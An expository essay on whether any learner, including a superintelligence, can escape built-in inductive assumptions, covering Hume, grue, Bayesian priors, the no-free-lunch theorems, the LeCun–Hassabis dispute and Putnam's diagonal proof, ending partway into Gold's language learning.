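# Can a superintelligence learn anything, or do its built-in assumptions always limit it?

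## What a learner has to assume before it can learn

Inductive inference is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. People do it when they expect the sun to rise tomorrow, and machine-learning systems do it when they predict the next word of a text. The observed cases never logically determine the unobserved ones, so every such prediction relies on an assumption from outside the data. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over whether these assumptions are justified, and since the 1960s mathematicians and computer scientists have proved theorems about what a learner with a given assumption can and cannot do. A superintelligence, meaning a system far better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks, would also have to learn from limited data, so it would need such assumptions too.

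Suppose a machine has read the bits 010101 and must predict the next one. Either 0 or 1 is consistent with those bits. Most people would say 0 because the string alternates, but a program that prints 01 three times and then prints 1 forever produces the same six bits, and a fair coin produces them one time in sixty-four.

The machine is a learner, which is a procedure that turns past observations into predictions or actions. A spam filter is another example. The environment is whatever produces the observations. In the puzzle, the environment is the source of the bits. For a chess program, it includes the opponent, whose replies depend on the program's moves.

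### Hume's argument

In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, asked what justifies drawing conclusions that go beyond the data. Bread has nourished people so far, and they expect the next loaf to nourish them too. Hume could find no argument that leads from the past loaves to the next one. He still accepted that people reason this way, and he thought only a fool or a madman would refuse to.

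Hume divides arguments into two kinds, demonstrative arguments and arguments from experience. A demonstrative argument works like a proof in geometry, where denying the conclusion leads to a contradiction. No such proof can show that the sun will rise tomorrow, because there is no contradiction in its failing to rise, just as there is none in something that looks like snow but tastes of salt. We could instead argue from experience that the past will probably remain a good guide because it has been one so far. But this assumes that what has held so far will hold next, which is what we were trying to show.

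The philosopher Leah Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls the missing premise the Uniformity Principle, which says that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. She also surveys replies to Hume. Kant held that reason can supply some knowledge of the world without experience, including knowledge about causes. David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster argued that a long regularity needs an explanation and that a law of nature is the best one. An opponent can ask why a law that covers only the cases seen so far would explain them any worse. Foster answers that a law with a time limit is more mysterious than one without. Even if it is, preferring the less mysterious law is another assumption that does not come from the data.

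Hume's own explanation was psychological. People who have often seen flame together with heat come to expect heat from flame, by custom. In machine learning terms, custom is an inductive bias, anything in a learner, stated or implicit, that makes it prefer one generalisation to another that fits the data equally well. An example is the preference for "alternates for ever" over "alternates for six bits, then all 1s". Machine learning is essentially automated induction, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), and its practical success has not removed the philosophical problem. A record of success is itself a set of past cases, so expecting the success to continue also relies on induction.

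### Grue emeralds and fitted curves

Granting that the future will resemble the past still leaves a problem, which the American philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in the mid-twentieth century. Suppose an object is "grue" if people observe it before some future date t and it is green, or if they do not observe it before t and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, those first observed after t will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, they will be blue. Both predictions fit every past observation, so "the future resembles the past" has no content until someone says in which respects.

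Goodman argued that "grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date. He defined a companion word, "bleen", with the two colours swapped. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define green, as grue before t and bleen afterwards. Goodman held instead that people may project the words they have used in successful predictions before. This describes what people do quite well, but as a justification it assumes that past success is a guide to the future, which Hume argued we cannot justify without circularity.

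Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a version of the puzzle in which one can count the alternatives. A learner must find a function that takes each whole number from 0 to 18 to another number in that range. It observes that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. What does 0 go to? The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which gives 0. But consider

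g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

keeping only the remainder after division by 19. The added product vanishes at all three observed points, so g fits them perfectly, and it sends 0 to 9. In all, 19^16 functions fit the three observations (about 288 quintillion), and they divide exactly evenly among the nineteen possible answers for 0.

A statistician would usually deal with this by restricting the hypothesis class, the set of possible environments that a learner can represent and consider. Learning theory recommends small classes because a good fit within a small class tends to carry over to new cases. The straight lines form a class of 361 members that includes f, but the cubics that begin x³ − 4x² form a class of the same size that includes g. The second class looks like cheating because the three authors built it after seeing the data. They admit this, but ask what makes the class look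 tailored other than the reader's existing preference for straight lines. The objection is fair against a person who picks the class afterwards, but it doesn't apply to a learner that had those cubics built in from the start. If g is the true function, that learner does well while the one with the straight lines fails.

The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested, roughly, that evolution gave creatures a useful sense of similarity, because those whose sense of similarity led to good predictions left more descendants. Ebtekar and colleagues test the idea on a toy model. Each creature in an infinite population computes one fixed function, and each day it survives only if it gives the right output for that day's input. After three days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor fits the data. If the original population was a uniform sample of all functions, only one survivor in nineteen gives the right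 output on the fourth day, the same rate as blind guessing. Selection helps only if the starting population was already biased towards some functions. In real biology it probably was, because simple molecular circuits form more easily than complicated ones. In that case, the bias came from chemistry, and evolution worked on it.

In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that machine learning needs bias, because a learner with no preferences beyond the data can only repeat its training examples. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) adds that at least one of the generalisations that fit the data gets every new case wrong. A bad bias may therefore leave a learner worse off than one that makes no predictions.

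### Choosing the simplest rule

The usual advice is to prefer the simplest rule, and computer science offers a precise measure of simplicity. A task is computable if some computer program can carry it out, given enough time and memory. Printing alternating bits is computable, but deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop is not. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run every program, and different universal machines correspond to different programming languages. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal machine. A million alternating bits have low complexity because the short program "print 01 half a million times" produces them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the list of tosses.

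An object's measured complexity depends on the machine, and *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains by how much. A program for one machine can run on another through a translator, so changing machines alters the complexity by at most the translator's length. This constant matters less per bit as a string grows. But for one particular string, such as 010101 and the bit after it, a person can pick a machine that makes the difference as large as they like. In some programming language, "alternate six times, then print 1s" is a single short command, and "alternate for ever" takes a page. This is the same problem as grue. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any set of preferences counts as a preference for simplicity in some language. Solomonoff's universal predictor weights programs by their length, so it has this problem too.

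### Bayes' rule and a prior of zero

A learner can also keep several hypotheses in play and give each a weight. The weights it holds before it sees any data are its prior; a doctor who thinks a rare disease unlikely before any test has a prior about it. Bayes' rule gives the new weight of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence if H is true. P(E) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the new weights add up to 1. Here is one update for the bit puzzle, with priors chosen for illustration.

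| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of 010101 | Prior × likelihood | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates for ever | 0.100 | 1 | 0.1000 | 0.869 |
| Fair coin | 0.899 | 1/64 | 0.0140 | 0.122 |
| Alternates for six bits, then all 1s | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.009 |

The learner now gives the next bit a 93% chance of being 0 (0.869 plus half of 0.122). The six bits moved much of the weight away from the coin, but the ratio between the two rules that fit is still 100 to 1, as it was before the data. The learner favors 0 over the grue-like alternative only because of its prior.

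Now suppose the following bits are all 1s. The first 1 reduces the score of "alternates for ever" to zero. Each 1 halves the coin's score and leaves the switching rule's score unchanged, so the switching rule becomes the most probable hypothesis after four 1s, at 0.53, and reaches about 0.99 after ten, sixteen bits into the sequence. If its prior had been one in a million instead of one in a thousand, it would have taken fourteen 1s rather than four to become the most probable.

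If the hypothesis that predicts all 1s had started with a prior of zero, no evidence could have raised its probability, because zero times any likelihood is zero. The learner would have been left with only the fair-coin hypothesis, and after a thousand 1s in a row it would still give the next bit an even chance of being 0. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to keep priors of 0 and 1 for matters of logic Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. A small positive prior does not guarantee a quick recovery. Recovery was fast in this example because the only remaining competitor was the coin, which predicted the 1s badly. If a rival hypothesis predicts the same bits for the next thousand years, the ratio between the two hypotheses' probabilities stays where the priors set it until their predictions differ.

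A learner can also give a hypothesis zero prior probability without anyone explicitly setting it to zero. Henderson describes a classic case in which a person draws balls from an urn with an unknown share of white ones, putting each ball back. If every possible share starts out equally likely, then after w white balls in N draws, the chance of white on the next draw is (w + 1)/(N + 2). After 90 white balls in 100 draws, that chance is 91/102, or about 0.89. If white counts as 1 and black as 0, and the same learner sees the sequence 010101 and so on, it never gives the correct next bit more than an even chance, however long the alternation lasts. The urn model treats the order of the draws as irrelevant, so its hypothesis class contains no hypothesis about order. The problem is non-realizable for this learner, meaning that the true environment lies outside its hypothesis class.

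Spreading the prior evenly over all possible sequences does include alternation, but it leaves the learner unable to learn anything. Every continuation of 010101 has the same weight, so the learner predicts 0 and 1 with equal probability whatever it has seen. Both this prior and the urn prior are "uniform" and have some claim to be neutral, but only the urn prior lets a learner pick up frequencies. According to Henderson, philosophers have largely given up looking for a prior that reason alone would dictate, and many now think that assumptions about the world enter through the prior.

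### What it means to solve a class of environments

Every learner's assumptions help it in some circumstances and hurt it in others, which Sterkenburg treats as a basic lesson of machine learning. He adds that precise versions of the lesson depend on what counts as success. Three standards of success are in common use, and a learner can meet one while failing another.

One standard requires the learner to succeed eventually, whichever member of the class turns out to be the real one. Its probability for the correct next bit must approach 1, or, if the source is random, its probabilities must approach the true ones. Sterkenburg calls such a learner reliable. The standard sets no deadline, so a learner that guessed at random for its first trillion bits before it began to learn could still be reliable.

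A learner may instead aim to do as well as any available rival. Its regret is how much worse it does than a chosen rival. Suppose the learner's loss on each bit is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to that bit. A learner that always gives probability one half loses 1 per bit, or 6 on 010101. A rival that is certain the bits will alternate, starting with 0, loses nothing, so the learner's regret is 6. A learner with low regret against every rival may still do no better than chance if no rival can predict the bits. How well a low-regret learner must do therefore depends heavily on which programs count as rivals. A program that stored next year's sports results would beat everybody at predicting them, but Ebtekar and colleagues accept a learner that does worse than this program, because nobody could have written it.

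The third standard is good average performance under some weighting of the environments. Under the priors in the table, a learner that ignores the switching rule loses very little on average, but it keeps failing forever wherever that rule holds. Which learner does best depends on the weights. If every sequence has equal weight, all learners predict half of the unseen bits correctly on average. The no-free-lunch theorems generalize this result.

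Whether there is a limit on what a superintelligence could learn therefore depends on the answers to three questions. Can any method succeed across an unrestricted class of environments, and by which of these standards? How much does a learner's starting assumption limit what it can later predict or do? If an agent starts with human-like assumptions, because people designed it or because it learned from human writing, could it abandon them?

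## The no-free-lunch theorems

A no-free-lunch theorem shows that all methods for some kind of problem do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. The best-known one about learning is in David Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), which compares learners by their errors on inputs they have not seen. A year later, Wolpert and William Macready published a similar theorem for optimisation, the search for the best of many options. People now cite both theorems in arguments about whether general intelligence is possible.

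### Four kinds of mushroom

Suppose an island has four kinds of mushroom: plain brown, spotted brown, plain red and spotted red. A forager knows that both brown kinds are edible and has to judge the two red kinds without tasting them. There are sixteen ways to label the four kinds as edible or poisonous, and four of them fit what the forager knows.

One method gives every new kind the most common label among the known kinds. Both known kinds are edible, so it labels the red ones edible too. The opposite method gives every new kind the less common label, so it labels the red ones poisonous.

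| True rule | Red plain | Red spotted | Copying the majority: correct | Opposite method: correct | Simplicity weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All are edible | edible | edible | 100% | 0% | 1/2 |
| Only brown ones are edible | poisonous | poisonous | 0% | 100% | 1/4 |
| All but the red spotted are edible | edible | poisonous | 50% | 50% | 1/8 |
| All but the red plain are edible | poisonous | edible | 50% | 50% | 1/8 |

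If the four rules count equally, both methods average 50%, and so does any other method, because whatever labels it gives the two red kinds, one rule agrees with both labels, two agree with exactly one, and one agrees with neither. The same count works for any other labels the forager might have started with, so the average over all sixteen rules is also 50%.

A prior can break the tie. The last column gives the most weight to the rule that uses no features, less to the rule that uses colour, and least to the two that need both colour and spots. With these weights, copying the majority averages 62.5% and the opposite method 37.5%. But a forager who has heard that red mushrooms are often poisonous might swap the first two weights, which would also swap the two averages.

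### The theorems and their conditions

In the general case there is a finite set of inputs and a finite set of labels, and a target is any function from inputs to labels. The learner sees the labels of some inputs. Its error is the share of the remaining inputs that it labels wrongly. If all targets have equal weight and there are k labels, every learner has an average error of

(k − 1)/k

whatever its training data. That is 1/2 for edible and poisonous, and 9/10 for a machine that reads the ten digits. This simple form comes from Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*; Wolpert's own version also covers learners and targets that involve chance. The proof takes one step. Under equal weights, the training labels carry no information about the label of an unseen input, so all k labels remain equally probable and no guess is better than another.

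The theorem depends on measuring error only on unseen inputs, so a learner gets no credit for remembering its examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) point out in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that most of learning theory measures error over all inputs, including those from training. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, regards neither measure as the right one, and uses the one limited to unseen inputs to separate generalising from memorising. The error measure must also meet a symmetry condition, which holds if every mistake counts equally.

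A version for sequences applies to predictors like the bit-guessing machine. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who guesses each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, given only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules, including perverse ones that expect a change after every repetition. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one.

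Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, deal with a learner that chooses where to look. Imagine a program that searches a map for the highest point and checks one square at a time. The map has a finite number of squares and of possible heights, and the program picks each new square on the basis of the ones it has checked. For any two such programs A and B,

Σ E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ E(Φ | f, m, B),

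where the sums run over all possible maps f, m is the number of squares checked, and Φ is any measure of success that depends only on the heights found, such as the highest so far. With 100 squares and ten possible heights there are 10^100 maps. Averaged over all of them, a program that always heads uphill does no better than one that heads downhill or one that picks squares at random. On nearly all of these maps, the height of a square has nothing to do with the heights around it. The theorem ignores running time, and it counts only distinct squares, although many practical programs waste effort by going back to squares they have already checked.

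A search program works in practice if it does well on the problems that actually come up. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) expresses a program's overall performance as a sum over problems, in which each term multiplies the probability of a problem by how well the program does on it. For example, the travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, and thousands of person-years of research have presumably fitted the algorithms for it to the kinds of maps that interest the researchers.

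### As many priors for one method as for its rival

Nobody believes that all targets are equally probable, but Wolpert argues that this doesn't help anyone choose a method unless they also say which targets are more probable. To show this, he averages over every possible prior over targets, giving each equal weight. By symmetry, every target then has the same average probability, and all methods again perform equally well on average.

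In the mushroom example, whatever weights the four rules have, we can exchange the weights of "all are edible" and "only brown ones are edible", and do the same with the other two rules. If copying the majority averaged 62.5% before the exchange, it averages 37.5% afterwards. Every prior that favours one method can be paired in this way with a prior that favours the other by the same margin. As Wolpert put it in 1996, there are, loosely speaking, as many priors for which method A beats method B as there are for which B beats A.

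Wolpert's favourite illustration compares cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods, with its opposite. In cross-validation, a researcher hides part of the data, trains each method on the rest, and keeps the one that does best on the hidden part. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst. The theorem implies that anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it. Wolpert admits that it is hard to construct targets where anti-cross-validation wins, and he can't imagine a scientist who would prefer it. But he argues that nobody has written down the assumption about the world that justifies preferring cross-validation.

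Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the step from targets to priors gains nothing, because the same objection applies to counting all priors equally. In 1996 Wolpert put the burden of proof on the user of an algorithm, who had no formal justification for it without showing that the true prior was a favourable one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must defend the equal weights, since he introduced them. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of the universe drawing its learning problems from a probability distribution.

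In the 2021 paper, Wolpert denies that the theorems rest on any belief about the universe. He calls the equal weights a mathematical tool, used to check whether one method can be better than another before anyone makes an assumption. That seems a fair defence, but it means the theorems give no reason to expect learners to perform equally well in the actual world. They establish only that mathematics alone cannot rank all learners by their average error.

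### Free lunches

Wolpert also lists results that favour some methods without any assumption about the targets, and calls them free lunches. One kind appears when the error measure breaks the symmetry condition. Suppose a forecaster's error is the square of the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is 0 or 1. If all targets are weighted equally, a forecast of 0 or 1 has an average error of 1/2, while a forecast of one half always has an error of 1/4. Forecasting one half does better only by hedging, without learning anything from the data.

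Another kind appears when we compare two methods target by target. In the mushroom example, there are sixteen rules and six choices of which two kinds the forager knows, and both methods toss a coin when the known labels are split. On the two rules that give all four kinds the same label, copying the majority is always right and the opposite method is always wrong. On the six rules that make two kinds edible and two poisonous, copying the majority is right a third of the time and the opposite method two thirds, because if the two known kinds share a label, the other two must have the opposite one. On the other eight rules, the methods tie.

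So the totals match, but copying the majority never falls more than 33 percentage points behind the opposite method, which can fall 100 points behind. Wolpert and Macready call such a difference a head-to-head minimax distinction. Someone who wants to avoid falling far behind has a reason to copy the majority, even without a prior. Wolpert replies that standard Bayesian decision theory gives no weight to this aim. He also treats the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's proposed solution to Hume's problem, which combines the advice of several forecasters, as a free lunch of the same type.

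The blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) defends the majority rule, arguing that it is always better to predict the more common class than the less common one, "for a reasonable definition of 'always'". Random sampling provides such a definition. If 70% of a million kinds of mushroom are edible, most of a random sample of a thousand will almost certainly be edible, and predicting "edible" for the rest will be right about 70% of the time. The opposite method does better only when the labels divide almost evenly, and then only slightly. Its average accuracy still equals the majority rule's when all targets are weighted equally, because nearly all targets divide almost evenly.

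Learning theory contains many guarantees of this sort, and they are consistent with Wolpert's theorem. They take the target as fixed and describe the random samples it would produce. A learner, however, has one sample and does not know the target. Suppose its rule fits a thousand examples perfectly. If nearly all targets are noise, the fit was almost certainly a fluke, and the rule will do no better than chance on new inputs. Wolpert therefore concluded in 1996 that a good fit to a large training set does not make low error on unseen inputs probable without some assumption about the targets, even for a learner with a restricted hypothesis class.

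### A world of noise

Lattimore and Hutter object to the equal weights. Even after a thousand years of blue skies, equal weights over all possible sequences of sky colours make a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one. The survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) agrees that learning is impossible under equal weights, as it was for the bit-guessing machine with a uniform prior over sequences.

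The equal weights are strange because they make the average over all targets almost entirely an average over tables of coin tosses, which a superintelligence can predict no better than anyone else. A target that assigns yes or no to each of 1,024 inputs can be written as a table of 1,024 bits. Fewer than one such table in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the table, because there are too few short descriptions. The targets that people want a machine to learn, such as which scans show a tumour or which sentences are grammatical, presumably belong to this tiny compressible minority.

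Lattimore and Hutter instead weight targets by simplicity, using the prior behind Solomonoff's universal predictor. They prove that some learner then has an average error below one half. This is because the target that labels everything 1 keeps a fixed share of the weight however many inputs there are, so a learner that has seen only 1s gains by predicting more of them. They call this result "extremely weak" because it requires the learner to have seen all but a fixed number of the inputs and guarantees only some advantage over guessing. They also construct a learner that does much better on structured problems, given good training data, though no computer could run it exactly.

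Wolpert replies that they have assumed a particular prior and shown that methods differ under it, which the theorems allow. Both sides accept the same mathematics. They disagree about whether a preference for simplicity is one assumption among many or the one that any sensible learner should start from. That preference is certainly an assumption about the world, and treating some possibilities as more probable than others is not enough to break the tie. Wolpert and Macready show that if the height of each square on the map comes from a separate roll of the same loaded die, some maps are far more probable than others and all search programs still tie. Because the rolls are independent, the heights of the squares already searched give no information about the rest.

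### Algorithms that take their assumptions as an input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker version of the theorem that doesn't rely on an average. They call a rule that goes from data to conclusions "data-only", and for every such rule there is some situation in which it does badly and another data-only rule does well. In a textbook version, the learner sees at most half of the possible inputs, and there is always a target on which its expected error is at least a quarter while another learner makes no errors. The proof assumes nothing about how common these targets are. So every data-only learner has an inductive bias that makes it fail on some problems that others can solve.

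Many standard algorithms, however, need a second input besides the data. Bayes' rule needs a prior. Another common procedure picks, from a class of hypotheses that the user supplies, the one with the fewest errors on the training data. Learning theory guarantees that, for suitable classes, this procedure makes good use of the class it is given, since its error approaches that of the best hypothesis in the class with enough random data. Picking the hypothesis with the *most* errors has no such guarantee. In this sense the two authors can call cross-validation better than anti-cross-validation without claiming that the universe is easy to learn about.

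This draws on a reply to Hume, who held that all reasoning from experience relies on the uniformity of nature. The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that every inference may need some assumption without all inferences needing the same one, just as everyone has a mother but no woman is everyone's mother. A doctor who predicts the course of an infection relies on assumptions about that disease and doesn't need a general principle about the universe. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this does not end the regress. The doctor's assumptions were learned from earlier cases, and learning them required further assumptions.

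I think their argument works for a statistics package, where a person who knows the subject chooses the model. It applies less well to a machine that works alone, which has to choose its own models. The assumption has then moved into the part of the machine that chooses. That part and the algorithm together are one more rule from data to conclusions, so the weaker theorem applies to the pair. Wolpert makes this point about scientists, arguing that someone with a fixed list of favourite methods and a fixed way to pick among them is another learning algorithm.

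### LeCun, Hassabis and general intelligence

In December 2025 the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", because human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men at length.

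Hassabis conceded the no-free-lunch point that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree around the problems it learns from. But he claimed that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and AI foundation models are approximately such systems because they approximate Turing machines. Approximating a Turing machine is not enough to make a system a general learner. A blank laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but it learns nothing. To learn a pattern, a machine must also find the right program from data.

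According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun expects machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". Most people would call that artificial general intelligence (AGI), so much of the dispute is about terminology.

A couple of months later, LeCun and three colleagues relied more on the theorem itself in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers beat him easily. They say people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. They reject as infeasible any definition of AGI that covers every computable task, citing the no-free-lunch theorem that no single algorithm works best for every problem.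 They propose aiming for a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill in the gaps where humans are incapable.

Part of this follows from the theorem, namely that a learner needs assumptions that fit its problems and that no learner beats every rival on all of them. But infeasibility doesn't follow, because the average runs over all functions, and nearly all of those are noise. A machine that outperformed people on every task with a pattern in it would still average 50% over all functions, like everybody else, because tiny losses on an enormous number of noisy targets would cancel its gains. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether such a machine is possible, and it sets no limit on the goal that Goldfeder and colleagues propose.

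The no-free-lunch theorems also don't favour narrow systems over broad ones. A learner's assumptions have to fit the world it is in, but the same assumption can help with many tasks. Both a driver and a surgeon, for example, rely on objects continuing to exist when nobody looks at them. The four authors also make a separate argument for specialisation, based on resources. They say that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks gives each task almost none, so a system that concentrates on a finite set will do better. The premise is reasonable if the tasks have nothing in common. If they share skills such as reading or arithmetic, energy used to learn one task also helps with others. How much the tasks share has to be measured, because a theorem about averages over all functions can't determine it.

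Majumdar (2026) argues more carefully, in *The Relativity of AGI*, that "general" has no meaning until someone specifies the tasks. Under the paper's definition, an agent is an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance, and limits on time, memory and other resources. Majumdar proves that the distribution matters using an agent that does one task well and another badly. The agent can pass the test for generality if all the probability is on the first task, but it fails if all the probability is on the second.

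This is right, and it is a useful check on vague claims, but it is a modest result. A chess rating also depends on the pool of opponents, and we can still learn a lot about the player from it. Someone who says that a machine can do all the work that people now do at a computer has specified the tasks well enough for the claim to be true or false.

Majumdar also describes generality as fragile because "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy it. The theorem he proves is weaker, since it requires moving more probability onto a task the agent fails than the failure rate the definition allows. Suppose the definition allows a 5% failure rate and an agent almost never fails. Moving 6% of the probability onto a task it cannot do disqualifies it, but moving 1% does not. A very small change can disqualify only an agent that is already close to the limit.

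In one form, Hassabis's claim is that a learner could eventually succeed on everything computable. The no-free-lunch theorems leave open whether such a learner exists. If every infinite sequence of bits has equal weight, the computable sequences together have a probability of zero, so a learner that eventually predicted every one of them correctly could still average 50% overall.

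## Putnam's proof that no computable method learns every computable pattern

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that every computable method of prediction fails on some computable sequence of bits. If Hassabis meant that a single machine could learn every computable pattern, the proof shows he was wrong, even for a machine with unlimited time, memory and data. Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who worked on inductive logic.

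### Carnap's inductive logic

Deductive logic deals with conclusions that follow from their premises. Carnap wanted a logic for cases where the evidence supports a conclusion without proving it. In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), he called the strength of this support the degree of confirmation and described it as a logical relation between two sentences. If he was right, people could calculate the degree of confirmation from a hypothesis and some evidence, much like working out a sum.

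Suppose there are four balls, each of which may be blue or not, giving sixteen possible arrangements. Carnap required each arrangement to start with a positive probability, so that his logic excluded nothing in advance. He also required the probabilities to stay the same if two balls swap names. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, this sorts the sixteen arrangements into five groups, according to how many balls are blue. Carnap eventually chose to give each group the same total probability and divide it equally among the group's arrangements. After three blue balls, the fourth is blue with probability 4/5. The urn rule, (w + 1)/(N + 2), gives the same answer and also ignores order.

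If there are infinitely many objects, a law such as "all ravens are black" could have a probability of zero. Carnap replied that what matters is the probability that the next raven is black.

### Putnam's two conditions

Putnam therefore asked how well such a logic could predict the next case. He imagined objects in a fixed order, each with or without some property, which amounts to a sequence of bits. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, sets out the two conditions he imposed:

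1. If the sequence follows a computable rule, the probability that the method gives to the correct next bit must eventually rise above one half and stay there.
2. The method must itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it.

Putnam's own version of the second condition required a way to calculate, at any point in the sequence, how many more confirming bits would push the probability above one half. Later writers usually require only that the method be computable.

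Carnap objected to the first condition. One of Putnam's examples was a law that puts red objects at the prime-numbered positions, and Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He wanted to consider only "laws of finite span", where each object depends on a fixed number of objects just before it. Alternation is such a law, but the prime-number law isn't. This restriction may be reasonable for physics, but a machine that could never learn to recognise the primes would hardly count as a general learner. Putnam also thought that existing scientific methods could establish a law like the prime-number one.

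### Building the sequence

No method meets both conditions. Given any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence one bit at a time. Before adding each bit, the program runs the predictor on the bits so far. If the predictor gives a 1 a probability above one half, the program adds a 0. Otherwise it adds a 1. The sequence is computable because a program generates it, but the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so it fails the first condition.

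Here is what happens to the urn rule, which statisticians call the rule of succession.

| Bits so far | Probability of 1 under the rule | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 |

The sequence begins 101010 and alternates forever, a pattern simple enough for a child to continue. Over these first six bits, the rule of succession has a total log loss of 7.1 bits, compared with 6 for a predictor that always assigns probability one half to each outcome.

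This is called a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's method of writing infinite sequences in a table and changing every digit on the diagonal to produce a sequence that isn't in the table.

The construction still works if we add a rule for alternation to the predictor. Suppose that whenever the last four bits alternate, the new predictor predicts with high confidence that they will go on alternating, and otherwise it uses the rule of succession. It learns alternation easily, but we can run the construction again on it. The first four bits are 1010 as before. The predictor then predicts a 1, so the next bit is 0, and the full sequence is the block 101001 repeated forever. If we add a rule for this block too, the construction gives a third sequence for the third predictor.

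It doesn't help to add infinitely many patterns at once. A program could generate an endless list of predictors, give each a starting weight, average their predictions, and update the weights by Bayes' rule. Sterkenburg, in his 2026 chapter, shows that this works very well for the predictors on the list. If one of them starts with weight w, the mixture's regret against it never exceeds

−log₂ w

on any sequence, however long. This is because the probability that the mixture gives to a sequence is at least w times the probability that the listed predictor gives to it. A predictor with a starting weight of 1/1,024 therefore costs the mixture at most ten bits of regret. But the mixture is itself a computable predictor, so the construction yields a computable sequence that defeats it, and no predictor that learns this sequence can be on the list.

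It follows that no program can list all the computable predictors and nothing else. Such a program would have to leave out the programs that never answer, and no program can identify all of those. A mixture over all computable predictors exists mathematically and meets the first condition, but no computer can calculate it. Solomonoff's universal predictor is also not computable, and Sterkenburg shows that the diagonal argument applies again at each higher level of computability.

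Letting the predictor guess at random doesn't get around the proof either. Legg (2006) points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that we can always make the next bit the one the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor is then right no more than about half the time.

### Can scientists do better?

Putnam blamed Carnap's approach and thought ordinary science could do better. He described a method that keeps a queue of the hypotheses people have proposed and always predicts with the first one that fits the data so far. If somebody proposes the true hypothesis, this method eventually adopts it and never gives it up. Carnap's approach, by contrast, seemed to Putnam to imply that "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)", which he found incredible.

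Sterkenburg, following the philosopher Kevin Kelly and colleagues, argues that the comparison isn't fair because Putnam's method relies on an outside source of hypotheses. If a program supplies them, the program and the queue together form a computable method, and the diagonal argument applies. If no program can imitate the source, as some believe of human creativity, a Bayesian learner could use the same source. Putnam himself saw that any method whose predictions depend only on past observations either isn't computable or misses some law.

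Putnam's proof gives people an advantage over machines only if human thought is not computable, and it contains no evidence of that. The proof also applies to a machine that rewrites its own code. The machine's original program and the data it has received determine its later rules, so the whole process is one computable method.

Twenty-five years later, in *Much Ado About Not Very Much* (1988), Putnam suggested that human intelligence might come from billions of bits of evolutionary "tinkering", with no "Master Program" to discover, and that AI might therefore never get very far in simulating it, though it has since done so. The diagonal argument rules out a method that learns every computable pattern, but not one that learns the patterns people care about, so it never supported this pessimism.

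### Gold: learning a language from examples

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* traces a tradition of research to Putnam's paper and to E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper "Language identification in the limit". In Gold's setting, a language is a set of strings. The learner knows only that the language belongs to a certain class. It sees one string at a time and guesses the language after each one. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guesses are all the same and correct, though it may never know that it has reached that point.

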